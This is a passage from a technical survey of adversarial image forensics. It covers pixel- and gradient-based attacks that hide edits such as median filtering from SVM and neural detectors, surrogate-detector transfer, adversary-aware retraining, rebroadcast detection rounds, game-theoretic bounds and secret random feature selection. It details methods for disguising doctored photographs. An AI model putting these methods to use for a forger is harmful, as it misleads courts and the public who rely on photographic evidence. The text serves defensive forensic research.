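### Measuring the effect of every pixel

An attacker can avoid converting features into pixels by changing the pixels directly and observing the classifier's score. *A Gradient-Based Pixel-Domain Attack against SVM Detection of Global Image Manipulations* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that raises a single pixel by one grey level, recomputes the score, records the difference and restores the pixel. After doing this for every pixel, it ranks the pixels by how much they affect the score. It then moves the most influential ones by one level each, in whichever direction lowers the score, and searches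 for the smallest number of changes that gets the image past the classifier's decision boundary. If changing a fifth of the pixels is not enough, the attack applies a batch of changes and measures every pixel again.

The median-filtered row from the earlier example, 12, 13, 13, 13, 13, has differences of −1, 0, 0, 0 and hence the triplets (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Raising the fourth pixel to 14 changes the differences to −1, 0, −1, 1 and the triplets to (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1). This change of one grey level removes the triplet of zeros, which median filtering makes unusually common.

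A single change hardly affects the score, but thousands add up because the attacker chooses each one to move the score in the same direction. If 50,000 changes each lower the score by 0.00002, they lower it by 1 in total. If the same changes had random signs and independent effects, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.004.

The attacker measures the effect of each pixel change separately, so the measurements become less reliable as the attack changes more pixels. For example, raising one pixel by a level increases its difference from the next pixel by 1, and raising only the next pixel decreases that difference by 1. Raising both leaves the difference unchanged, so the attacker gets neither effect. Changing only the most useful pixels makes such interference less common.

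Lorch and colleagues tested how many pixels the attack should change before measuring again. Smaller batches produced less distortion because the measurements were more up to date, but the attack got stuck more often on images that the detector still rejected. Changing 0.1% of the pixels per round instead of 20% raised the average number of rounds from 1 to 29 at a safety margin of 0, and to 61 at the largest margin.

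Each round is slow. In their 2018 paper on random feature selection, Chen and colleagues reported that the same attack took an average of about two hours per image on a four-core computer. Most photographs in their collection would have had about 760,000 pixels after shrinking, and the attack has to try a change to each one. The 2017 paper includes a faster way of estimating the effects of these changes. Some computation can always be saved, because a pixel belongs to at most four triplets in each of the eight directions, so a trial change affects at most 32 of the several million triplets in the picture. Two hours is a minor inconvenience to an editor disguising one photograph, but a researcher with 600 test images would need 50 days of computing, which limits how thoroughly anyone can test a defence.

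Lorch and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack because it uses only the detector's score. The editor would need a working copy of the detector that displays the score, but would not need to know the features, kernel or support vectors. A copy that displays only a verdict would be much less useful, since changing one pixel by one level almost never changes the verdict.

### How little the pictures change

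The 2017 attack fooled SVM detectors for histogram stretching, adaptive histogram equalization and median filtering in every case, with a PSNR between 50 and 70 dB. If every changed pixel moved by one level, 50 dB would mean changing about two pixels in three, and 70 dB about one in 150.

In the 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues also attacked the feature vectors directly, without requiring the resulting features to belong to a real picture. Like the attack on pixels, this succeeded on all 600 test images for each of the four detectors. The table shows how far the attack moved the feature vector, relative to the vector's length, next to the PSNR of the attack on pixels. The stopping values are the SVM's estimated probability that the image is manipulated.

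| Operation | Feature-space attack, change in features (stop at 0.5) | Pixel attack, PSNR (stop at 0.5) | PSNR (stop at 0.3) | PSNR (stop at 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalization | about 5% | 54.5 dB | 53.1 dB | 52.0 dB |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | about 12% | 56.8 dB | 56.4 dB | 54.2 dB |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | about 11% | 56.8 dB | 55.5 dB | 53.4 dB |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | about 11% | 56.4 dB | 54.7 dB | 52.6 dB |

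Hiding equalization took about 1.7 times as much squared error in the pixels as hiding a 3 × 3 median filter, even though the attack had to move the features less than half as far. The distance an attack moves the features is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it changes the picture, and a researcher who attacks only the features may misjudge which detectors are easier to fool.

A large median filter alters a photograph much more visibly than a small one, but hiding either took about the same amount of added distortion when the attack stopped at the detector's boundary. The distortion needed to hide an operation depends on how far the image lies from that boundary, and only indirectly on how much the operation itself degraded the image. Lowering the detector's probability of manipulation from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplied the squared error by 1.8 to 2.4, with the largest increase for the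 largest filter.

All these figures are for attacks on the very detectors that judged the results.

### Replacing the rounding step with a smooth one

An attacker who could calculate the effects of all pixels at once, as attackers do with neural networks, would not need to measure them one at a time. Rounding in the SPAM features prevents this calculation. In the 50-feature variant that Lorch and colleagues use, the program divides each residual by 4.5 and rounds the result. A residual of 1.0 and one of 2.2 both become 0, while 2.3 becomes 1. A small change in a pixel therefore usually has no effect on the counts, and occasionally moves a whole run of residuals from one cell of the table to another. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot use it to decide whether to make a pixel lighter or darker.

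The rest of the calculation causes no such trouble. Filtering is a weighted sum, and the final features are averages. Cozzolino and colleagues had already rewritten features of this kind as a small neural network in *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). Their network compares each run of four residuals with 81 templates, one for each possible pattern, and assigns the run to the closest. The attacker can replace this all-or-nothing choice with a soft one, in which pattern t receives the share

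exp(s mₜ) / Σ exp(s mᵢ), summed over all patterns i

where mₜ is minus the distance to template t and s sets how sharp the choice is. In a simplified case with one residual and two cells, a residual of 2.2 lies 2.2 from the cell for 0 and 2.3 from the cell for 4.5. With s = 1, the cells receive shares of about 52% and 48%, and a slight change in the residual shifts both. With s = 100, the nearer cell receives more than 99.99%, which is almost the original rounding, and the slope nearly vanishes again.

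Cozzolino and colleagues wanted to improve the features, whereas Lorch and colleagues attack the detector. They use the soft choice only to calculate the slope, and compute the score from the exact SPAM features. They therefore choose changes to the image with an approximation but test them on the real detector. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, to break defences that protect a classifier by making its slopes useless.

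Lorch and colleagues then use the slope in an existing attack, DDN (decoupling direction and norm), to search for the least distorted image that passes the detector. DDN moves the image along the slope within a distortion limit, rounding the pixels at each step. The limit shrinks a little whenever the image passes the detector and grows whenever it fails. The search runs for 1,000 steps, so it keeps looking for a smaller change after it has found one that works.

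Lorch and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 100 enlarged 512 × 512 pixel patches. The table gives the average root mean squared change each attack needed against an ordinary SVM. A margin of 25, for example, means the attacked patch must score at least as well as a quarter of the pristine ones.

| Safety margin | Measuring each pixel | Smooth approximation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0.193 | 7% |
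| 1 | 0.333 | 0.282 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.370 | 0.304 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.403 | 0.322 | 20% |
| 75 | 0.440 | 0.340 | 23% |
| 90 | 0.496 | 0.355 | 28% |

At the boundary, the two attacks differ by 0.014, which is small compared with the variation among patches (a standard deviation of at least 0.05 for both attacks). The difference grows steadily with the margin. Both attacks succeeded on all 100 patches, except that the newer one failed on one patch at the largest margin.

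Lorch and colleagues conclude that the newer attack does better because it continues to reduce the distortion after its first success, not because it uses a better slope. To test the slope's effect, they gave the new slope to the older attack and ran it against a combined detector. The average change rose to 0.281, compared with 0.244 for the older attack in its original form and 0.224 for the newer one. They suspect that the older attack suits its own measurements. It moves pixels by one whole level, and raising a pixel by one level measures exactly that effect, whereas a slope describes much smaller changes. The smooth approximation matters because it is fast enough to make 1,000 steps practical.

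Testing a defence with the older attack therefore overstates how much distortion an attacker needs, especially one who wants a comfortable margin. Even the newer figures are only upper limits, since neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change that works.

### Attacking a copy of the detector

The editor of the street photograph is more likely to know how such detectors work than to have the one the police use. Without that detector, the editor can still build a surrogate. They collect photographs, median-filter copies of them, compute the SPAM features, train an SVM to tell the two sets apart, and attack the SVM with any of the methods above.

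If the editor could submit pictures to the real detector, they could label their training photographs with its verdicts, and the surrogate would also learn the detector's mistakes. Biggio and colleagues did this with the PDF detectors, but got similar results with the files' true labels because the real detectors classified almost every file correctly. True labels should also work about as well for SPAM detectors that are nearly perfect on images like their training images. An editor who filtered the photographs already knows their true labels.

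The surrogate PDF detectors trained on only 100 files, while the real ones trained on 500, yet the attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. But the test favoured the attacker because both sets of files came from the same collection. An editor whose camera differs from those in the police training set would not have that advantage. The pixel-measuring attack of 2017 was tested in conditions closer to the editor's. Its inventors found that it remained effective when the attacker's SVM had trained on a different dataset from the analyst's.

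An attack built on a surrogate detector carries over to the real one if both detectors' scores fall in roughly the same direction. Suppose both are linear SVMs, and the angle between their weight vectors is θ. If the shortest path to the real boundary has length 1, an attacker who follows the surrogate's direction has to travel 1/cos θ, which is 1.25 at 37 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, the attacker never reaches the boundary.

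The two directions should be similar if both detectors use the same features and look for the same operation, because the filter shifts every photograph's statistics in much the same way. They will differ more if the editor guesses the wrong window size, or if the photographs differ in denoising or JPEG quality. The editor may also copy the wrong kind of detector. Barni and colleagues combine an ordinary SVM with one-class classifiers, so an editor who copies only the SVM has no surrogate for the one-class classifiers.

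A safety margin makes up for some of these errors by moving the image the extra distance needed when the attack's direction is off by a moderate angle. It does not help when the direction is completely wrong, which is how choosing features secretly can protect a detector. Lorch and colleagues cite several studies that found a margin necessary for attacks to transfer.

In their results, moving from the boundary to a margin of 1 raised the average change from 0.193 to 0.282, an increase of 46%. Going on to a margin of 90 added only another 26%. Few pristine images score close to the boundary, so most of the change is needed to cross the gap between the classes, and relatively little to go deep into the pristine region. An editor who cannot test the result on the real detector has a good reason to accept the extra change.

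The surrogate can also be a poor guide to the real detector in regions where it had no training photographs. Biggio and colleagues warn that, with a small training set, the attack may end in such a region at a point that only the surrogate accepts. In the PDF experiments, mimicry brought no significant improvement when the attacker had only a surrogate, although it should help by steering the attack towards genuine photographs, which any good detector accepts.

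### Making the detector report something else

De Natale, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) extended mimicry to neural networks that detect splicing. Their attack uses gradients to alter the network's internal representations of the image, which play the role that SPAM features play for an SVM. It can hide the real manipulation and also make the detector flag a fictitious one elsewhere in the image. If the editor of the street photograph used this attack, the detector might flag an untouched shop window but not the patch of pavement that covers the bystander.

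## Detecting the attack itself and how the attacker answers

An analyst who suspects that the editor of the street photograph has hidden the median filtering can look for traces of the hiding. In their 2018 overview, Barni and colleagues call this the most common defence. An attacker corrects the statistics that one detector measures and has no reason to protect others, so the correction often disturbs those other statistics.

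### Repairing one statistic disturbs another

Some detectors of double JPEG compression examine the first digits of the frequency coefficients. If a second compression has left too many coefficients that start with 2 and too few that start with 1, an attacker can correct the first digits by lowering some 2s to 1 and some 20s to 19. But each change from 20 to 19 also turns a second digit of 0 into a 9. In data that follow Benford's law, the second digit is 0 about 12% of the time and 9 only 8.5% of the time, so a surplus of 9s stands out. Balado and Silvestre's attack avoids this surplus by repairing the later digits too.

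The noise that fills the gaps in a JPEG histogram has a similar side effect. Compression may have rounded a coefficient of 3 down to 0, and the attacker, who can't know that it was 3, draws a random value such as −2. The histogram of thousands of coefficients comes out right, but nearly every individual value is wrong, and these errors appear as grain in the picture. *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* shows how an analyst can detect this attack regardless of which table of step sizes the first compression used. Singh and Singh (2019) look for the grain in a table of how often neighbouring values occur together, which they compute from a difference image.

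Attackers can hide contrast enhancement by repairing an image's histogram. The pixel-pair statistics of De Rosa and colleagues detect this repair, and they work about as well as histogram tests on images that haven't been attacked. A later attack by Ravi and colleagues weakens both kinds of test.

An analyst can also combine several detectors, for instance one for median filtering and one for the traces left by hiding it, and flag an image if either responds. This raises the false-alarm rate. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of pristine images and their errors are independent, the pair flags 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. To stay at 5% overall, the analyst has to lower each detector's false-alarm rate to about 2.5%, and each then misses more manipulated images.

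### Training on attacked images

The other way to catch an attack is to keep the features and change the training set. The analyst runs the attack on many manipulated images, adds the results to the manipulated class, and retrains the classifier. This can work only if the features distinguish attacked images from pristine ones, and Nowroozi lists the SPAM features among those that do.

Barni, Chen and Tondi (2016), in *Adversary-aware, data-driven detection of double JPEG compression*, improved a universal attack on detectors that use only the histograms of JPEG coefficients, and it worked well against three such detectors. They then trained an SVM to recognise images altered by the attack, and the SVM also performed well. They consider it unfair to test an attack only against detectors designed without considering it, and conclude that effective attacks are much harder to develop than one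 might expect.

The analyst doesn't know which attack to expect and can't train a detector on all of them. A year later, Barni and colleagues proposed training only on the "most powerful attacks", meaning those that do the most damage to a detector trained without any attacks. They reasoned that a detector that copes with these should also cope with milder ones. When the detector uses only histograms and the attacker has a fixed limit on pixel changes, the strongest attack can be derived from theory. That theory doesn't fit shrinking or rotating a picture, because the pixels move and a pixel-by-pixel comparison means little, so they chose the most powerful attacks by experiment.

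Their SVM used 960 features, made up of the 686 SPAM features and 274 statistics of JPEG coefficients. The pristine class contained photographs saved once as JPEG at quality 85. The manipulated class contained photographs saved first at a quality between 50 and 80 and then again at 85, with or without processing in between. They counted any second compression as a sign of processing, because someone who edits a JPEG usually saves it as a JPEG again.

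The ordinary SVM recognised plain double compression perfectly but failed after most kinds of processing. The two most harmful were shrinking the picture to 90% of its size and the attack that hides JPEG traces with a median filter and faint noise. Learning to recognise one did not help with the other, so Barni and colleagues retrained the detector with examples of both. It was still weak on pictures resized or rotated by copying the nearest pixel, so they added examples of nearest-pixel shrinking and trained it a third time. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a selection of their tests.

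| Processing between the two compressions | Ordinary SVM | Trained on two attacks | Trained on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Median filter and noise (in training) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking, smooth interpolation (in training) | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shrinking, nearest pixel (in training the third time) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Rotation, nearest pixel | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
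| Mirroring | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Median filter alone | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Enlargement | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cropping off the 8 × 8 grid | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Denoising | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive histogram equalization | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The rows for mirroring, enlargement and cropping support the idea best, because the detector improved a great deal on them without having seen any examples in training. The last row, however, shows that the detector became worse at recognising equalized pictures after retraining, though it had recognised them easily before.

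These figures are areas, not error rates, so we can't tell from them how many manipulated images the detector would miss at 1% false alarms. They also average over different qualities for the first save. Every area was at least 0.95 when that quality was 65, but when it was 80, close to the final 85, the area was 0.79 for denoising and 0.78 for nearest-pixel shrinking.

In his thesis, Nowroozi tested the same detector on photographs from two other collections. The areas for shrinking and rotation stayed between 0.81 and 0.97, but the area for plain double compression fell from 0.99 to 0.86 on one collection and 0.87 on the other. Changing the cameras therefore lowered the area more than most of the processing did. The detector also did worse on patches. Without any attack, the area was 0.82 for patches of 536 × 356 pixels and 0.78 for patches half as wide and half as high, so an examiner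 could not rely on this detector to find which part of a picture someone had edited.

### The attacker moves next

The shrinking, the rotation and the filter with noise in these tests were fixed procedures, chosen without regard to the retrained detector. Barni and colleagues raise this objection to adversary-aware training themselves in the 2018 overview. A retrained detector recognises images prepared against the detector it replaced, but if the attacker gets the new one, the analyst faces the same problem again.

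The editor of the street photograph can still use the attack that measures the effect of each pixel against the retrained SVM, because that attack works with any score. The analyst can then train again on the new attacked images, and the cycle repeats. Nowroozi calls this a cat-and-mouse loop and thinks its outcome is hard to foresee. But if each round forces the editor to damage the picture more, the analyst eventually wins.

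### Six rounds on recaptured images

*Rebroadcast Attacks* (Fan, Agarwal and Farid, 2018) works through several rounds of detection and evasion. A rebroadcast image is a doctored picture that someone has photographed from a print or a screen, scanned from a print, or captured as a screenshot. Photographing the doctored picture gives the forger a file with all the properties of a camera original, and a good recapture detector would take that option away.

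The dataset contained 14,500 original photographs from 1,294 cameras and 14,500 recaptured ones, made with hundreds of different screens, printers, scanners and cameras. A neural network classified 98.6% of the 64 × 64 pixel test blocks correctly. The researchers then attacked their own detector by gradient descent, the same principle as the attacks on SVMs. The network detected 98.5% of 630,000 recaptured blocks before the attack and 0.005%, or about 30 blocks, after it. The attack changed the blocks by an average MSE of 0.96, roughly one grey level per pixel.

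Each later round started with a new network trained on the originals, the recaptured blocks, and the attacked blocks from all earlier rounds. Fan and colleagues kept the number of training examples constant by using fewer of each kind. They then attacked the new network, always starting again from the unattacked recaptured blocks. The new network recognised every kind of block it had trained on with over 97% accuracy, but failed on the fresh attack. This happened six times in a row. The attack did have to distort the blocks more, with the MSE rising from 1.0 in the first round to 14.7 in the sixth, a PSNR of about 36 dB.

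The second, third, fourth and fifth networks caught most of the blocks that fooled the sixth. An analyst who had kept the earlier versions and run them all would have defeated this attacker.

In the second experiment, the attacker therefore had to get past every network so far. The attack still mostly worked in the third round, but the MSE had reached 102.7, or about ten grey levels per pixel. Fan and colleagues stopped there because changes that large would presumably look suspicious and further rounds seemed pointless.

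Then they repeated the second experiment with one difference. The attacker took steps a tenth as large when descending the gradient.

| Round | MSE, newest network only | MSE, all networks so far | MSE, all networks so far, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 102.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | not run | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12.1 | not run | 2.1 |
| 6 | 14.7 | not run | 3.5 |

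With smaller steps, the attacker got past six networks at once with less distortion than the first attacker had needed for the second network alone. At round three, the first attack needed about 200 times as much distortion to get past all the networks. The networks differed slightly between the two experiments, since each series trained on its own attacker's images, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Most of the defence's apparent strength after the second experiment came from a clumsy attack. Testing a defence with only one version of an attack risks overestimating it in the same way.

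The last column roughly doubles each round, and at that rate it would pass 100 after five more rounds. Fan and colleagues leave open whether it would. Each extra network also adds false alarms. If each network wrongly flags up to 3% of genuine blocks and the errors are independent, an analyst who requires a block to pass all six would reject up to 17% of genuine blocks.

All three attackers had perfect knowledge of the networks. Fan and colleagues did not test an attacker with less knowledge. They also attacked only separate blocks, so it is unknown whether someone could join attacked blocks into a full photograph that still passes.

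### The contest as a game

Game theory replaces the sequence of rounds with an analysis of which choices both sides would settle on if each anticipated the other. A two-player game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In forensic games, the analyst's payoff is usually the probability of detecting a forgery and the attacker's is the negative of that probability. Such a game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

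Suppose the analyst can run only one of two tests, because each alone produces as many false alarms as the analyst is allowed. One test detects median filtering, and the other detects traces left by hiding it. The entries are invented detection rates.

| | Editor does not hide the filter | Editor hides the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst tests for the filter | 90% | 20% |
| Analyst tests for hiding | 10% | 80% |

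If the analyst always tests for the filter, the editor hides it. If the analyst always tests for hiding, the editor stops hiding, and the analyst should go back to testing for the filter. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both choose at random. If the analyst tosses a coin to choose the test, the detection rate is 50% whatever the editor does. If the editor hides the filter four times in seven, the analyst can't get a detection rate above 50%.

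Stamm, Lin and Liu (2012), in *Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video*, studied a version of this dilemma in which the forger chooses how strong to make the attack, not just whether to use it. Adding or deleting video frames leaves a trace, and the attack that hides this trace leaves another. A stronger attack removes more of the first trace but leaves more of the second. The analyst runs a detector for each trace and sets the two thresholds, subject to a limit on false alarms. At equilibrium, neither the forger nor the analyst can do better by changing only their own choice.

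Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, object that this kind of game fixes the attack in advance and only tunes its settings. The equilibrium shows how strongly the forger should apply that particular attack. It does not apply if the forger uses a different attack or the analyst uses a third detector.

### The source identification game

In Barni and Tondi's source identification game, the attacker may alter an image in any way within a distortion limit. The game models each image as a sequence of n pixels drawn independently from a grey-level distribution, which is P_X for pristine images and P_Y for manipulated ones.

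The analyst's strategy is a set of histograms to accept as pristine. This set must keep the false alarm rate below 2^(−λn), where λ is a positive number that sets how strict the limit is. The attacker's strategy is a plan for moving pixels between grey levels, with an average distortion per pixel of at most L. The payoff is the missed detection rate, which the attacker wants to raise and the analyst wants to lower.

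Barni and Tondi describe the solution. The analyst should accept an image with histogram h when

D(h ‖ P_X) < λ − |X| log₂(n + 1) / n

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and |X| is the number of grey levels. The second term on the right becomes negligible for large images. The attacker should move the pixels so that the histogram ends up as close to P_X, in the same divergence, as the limit L allows.

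Neither rule depends on guessing what the other player will do. The analyst's rule does not involve P_Y or L, and it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice against every attack, at least in the limit of very long sequences. Barni and Tondi consider this much more useful than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because players are not guaranteed to reach one, whereas a rational analyst will certainly play a dominant strategy and a rational attacker will expect it.

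In the earlier example with two grey levels, pristine images are 70% white and 30% black, and manipulated ones are half and half. With n = 100,000 pixels and λ = 0.01, the analyst accepts divergences below about 0.0097 bits. An unattacked manipulated image has a divergence of 0.126. If the attacker turns 10% of the pixels from black to white, the histogram becomes 60% white and 40% black and the divergence falls to 0.033, which is still too high. The image passes when the attacker changes about 15% of the pixels.

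The analyst can make the attacker's task harder by choosing a smaller λ and accepting more false alarms. As λ approaches zero, the share of pixels the attacker must change approaches 20%, the amount that makes the histograms identical. This limit is the security margin, beyond which no histogram test can distinguish the two sources. If the attacker changes a smaller share, both error rates shrink exponentially as the images grow.

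A real analyst doesn't know P_X and has to estimate it from examples. In the 2013 version of the game, both players have only training sequences from the pristine source. For a given λ, this favours the attacker, who can disguise a larger set of sources than if P_X were known. The advantage disappears as λ goes to zero. The set is the same whether the attacker has the analyst's training data or an independent sample, so within this game, an analyst gains nothing in the long run by keeping the training images private.

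### A floor under every detector's error

The security margin applies only to analysts who look at histograms. Böhme and Kirchner give a bound that applies to every possible detector. It uses ε, their limit on the divergence between attacked images and the images they imitate. A verdict is computed from the image, and computation can't create a difference that was not there. The verdicts on the two groups can therefore differ by no more than the images do. For a yes-or-no verdict this means

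P_fa log₂( P_fa / (1 − P_md) ) + (1 − P_fa) log₂( (1 − P_fa) / P_md ) ≤ ε

with ε in bits. If ε is zero, the two sides of the verdict must balance exactly, and P_md = 1 − P_fa. The detector is then no better than one that ignores the image and flags a fixed share at random. For a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of pristine images, the inequality gives these floors:

| ε (bits) | Lowest possible missed detection rate |
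|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 | 40% |

An attacker who achieved 0.1 bits would be hard for any detector to catch, including detectors not yet invented. Barni and Tondi see this independence from any particular detector as an implicit first step towards finding the equilibrium of a general forensic game.

However, ε refers to the whole image. If the pixels were independent and each contributed a divergence of 0.0001 bits, an image of 100,000 pixels would reach 10 bits, and the floor would drop to about 0.06%. Larger images give the analyst more evidence, so an attacker has to imitate each pixel's statistics more closely to be equally safe.

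### What the models assume

Nobody can calculate ε for real photographs because the two distributions are unknown. Existing collections of forgeries help little. Böhme and Kirchner found that typical collections contain pictures with a patch copied in without careful blending into the scene, and that the few realistic collections do not overcome the trade-off between quality and quantity. The bound therefore describes what a perfect attacker could achieve, but it cannot be used to check whether a particular attacker has achieved it.

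Barni and Tondi's game can be solved because it assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true of photographs, and limits the analyst to the histogram. Against an analyst who counts pairs or triplets of pixels, the security margin understates how much the attacker has to distort the image.

The game also assumes a single pristine source. With very many independent pixels, all pristine images from that source have almost the same histogram, so the analyst can reject any image that deviates from it. But pristine photographs of a snowfield and of a street at night have very different histograms. An analyst who applied the equilibrium rule with an average histogram for P_X would flag most genuine photographs. The variety among real photographs also helps the attacker, because a forgery only has to resemble some plausible photograph.

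The distortion limit is another simplification. It adds up changes pixel by pixel, so it can't describe an attacker who rotates or crops the picture, even though these operations were among the most damaging to the ordinary double JPEG detector. Nowroozi concludes that it is often hard to define a game that is both solvable and faithful to the forensic problem, particularly when the two sides interact in complicated ways.

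In Barni and Tondi's game, only the maker of a manipulated image acts against the analyst. But someone might also alter a genuine photograph to make a detector flag it, perhaps to discredit it in court. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) notes that it is reasonable to consider an adversary who acts under every hypothesis, and reports that such games have equilibria in which the players choose their strategies at random.

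Most of these games also assume that both players know all the possible strategies and payoffs. *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) relaxes this assumption. In its game, the forger copies the sensor noise of one camera into a picture from another, which raises the picture's noise level, and the analyst checks for the excess. As in the game about video, the forger has to balance how convincing the copy is against how much noise it adds, but here the two players have unequal information. In simulations, this difference markedly changed how well the analyst detected the forgeries.

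## Keeping the choice of features secret

Retraining a detector on attacked images stops helping once the attacker has the retrained detector. Chen and colleagues therefore keep part of the detector secret. Their analyst picks k of the 686 SPAM features at random and trains the SVM on those alone. The random choice acts as a key, so the editor of the street photograph can know in detail how such detectors work without knowing which features this one uses.

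Keeping the choice secret depends on the features overlapping. Many of the 686 features respond to the same smoothing or sharpening, so a detector can do without most of them. There are about 10³⁸ possible sets of 20 features, and the analyst can use almost any of these sets.

The attacker knows everything about the detector except which subset of features the analyst chose, and can't query the detector. The attacker can still train the same SVM on all 686 features, attack that SVM, and hope the result also gets past the analyst's detector, which uses only the chosen subset.

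Some earlier detectors answered at random for inputs near their decision boundary. According to Chen and colleagues, this only makes the attacker work harder, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Image authentication systems often combine pixels with random weights, but forensic traces are too weak for this to work, so the analyst has to choose at random from features already known to capture them.

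### How much accuracy the analyst gives up

Chen and colleagues first study the idea in a simplified model, in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Manipulated images have the mean vector u and pristine ones have −u. Both classes have the same covariance matrix S, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The best detector is then linear. It computes

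d(x) = w′x, with w = S⁻¹u

and flags the image if the result is positive. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row. For manipulated images, the average score lies z standard deviations above zero, where

z = √(u′ S⁻¹ u)

Both error rates equal the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. At z = 4 that is about 0.003%, or one image in 30,000.

A detector that uses only k of the n features has a shorter mean vector uᵣ and a smaller covariance matrix Sᵣ. Its z-value is

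zᵣ = √η × z, with η = (uᵣ′ Sᵣ⁻¹ uᵣ) / (u′ S⁻¹ u)

The loss factor η is at most 1 and shrinks as the analyst uses fewer features. If the features are independent and all have the same mean and variance, η is k/n. With 300 features and z = 4, a detector that uses half of the features has a z-value of 2.83 and an error rate of about 0.2%. A detector that uses a tenth of them has a z-value of 1.26 and an error rate of about 10%.

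### How often the attack still works

The attacker moves the feature vector towards the full detector's boundary by the shortest route:

x\* = x − α d(x) w / ‖w‖²

At α = 1 the vector lands on the boundary, and a larger α adds a safety margin. Against the full detector this always works. Against the detector with k features, the z-value becomes

z_att = z (η − θ) / √(η + θ² − 2ηθ), with θ = α (uᵣ′ Sᵣ⁻¹ wᵣ) / ‖w‖²

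where wᵣ contains the entries of w for the chosen features. A negative z_att means that the detector misses more than half of the attacked images. For independent features with equal variance, θ = αη and the formula simplifies to

z_att = z η(1 − α) / √(η + α²η² − 2αη²)

For half the features and α = 1.2, the numerator is 4 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.4 and the denominator is √0.26 = 0.51, so z_att is −0.78 and the detector misses 78% of attacked images. The table gives results for 300 independent features and z = 4.

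| Features used | Error without attack | Missed under attack, α = 1.2 | Missed under attack, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 75 | 2% | 68% | 98% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 90% |

The attack can fail because the attacker chose its length for a different detector. Suppose a manipulated image has two independent features with values 3 and 1, and the full detector adds them to get 4. An attack with α = 1.2 subtracts 2.4 from each, leaving 0.6 and −1.4. The sum is now −0.8, so the full detector accepts the image. A detector that uses only the second feature also accepts it, but one that uses only the first still gives a positive score and flags it.

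An attacker can overcome this by increasing α. With α = 2 the two values become −1 and −3, and all three detectors accept the image. In the model with independent features, α = 2 reflects every manipulated vector across the boundary, which gives the attacked images exactly the same distribution as pristine ones, so no detector can tell them apart, whichever features it uses. The attacker has to move the features 1.67 times as far as with α = 1.2. If SPAM features were independent, drawing them in secret would therefore make an attack somewhat harder but would not stop a determined attacker.

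The formula for z_att assumes that the attacker changes every image, including the few that the full detector already misses. It is therefore a good approximation only when z is much larger than 1.

### Why related features help the analyst more

SPAM features are not independent, which changes both the direction and the length of the attack. For example, two features might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, so they mostly rise and fall together. Manipulated images average 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and pristine ones average −2 and −1. The best detector that uses both has a score proportional to 2x₁ − x₂. Although manipulated images have higher values of the second feature on average, the detector subtracts it to cancel much of the noise that the two features share.

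A typical manipulated image, with feature values 2 and 1, scores 3. The shortest route across the boundary, with α = 1.2, lowers the first feature to 0.56 and raises the second to 1.72. The score falls to −0.6, so the detector that uses both features accepts the image. Detectors that use only one of the two features still flag it. Increasing α to 2 changes the values to −0.4 and 2.2, which evades the detector that uses only the first feature but moves the image further into the range flagged by the detector that uses only the second.

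Chen and colleagues simulated 300 dependent features, averaging over 500 random choices of the statistics and the subset. As k, the size of the subset, decreased, the missed detection rate under attack fell much faster than with independent features. Below a certain k it rose again towards 50%, because so few features could not separate the classes even without an attack. A detector therefore needs more features when they are dependent than when they are independent.

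The improvement was larger when the features had similar variances. In 1,000 random examples, the attack's direction differed most from the best direction in this case, and with small subsets the two were almost at right angles. Raising α from 1.2 to 2 then made little difference, since most of the extra movement was in a useless direction. Random weighted sums of all the features worked about as well as a random subset, but a subset takes less computation because the analyst only has to compute the chosen features.

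### Tests on SPAM features

Chen and colleagues then tested the idea on the RAISE photographs, using adaptive histogram equalization and median filtering, two manipulations that SVMs had detected without error using all 686 features. They trained detectors on random subsets of 1 to 600 features, with 100 subsets of each size. The attacker had a full-feature SVM trained on the same photographs, which is close to the best possible surrogate. A linear SVM separated the classes poorly with fewer than 100 to 200 features, so the detectors used a Gaussian kernel.

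Without an attack, detectors using one randomly chosen feature classified about 80% of images correctly for equalization and 70% for the 3 × 3 median filter. Detectors using 20 features missed 1.3% of equalized images and no median-filtered ones, and had almost no false alarms.

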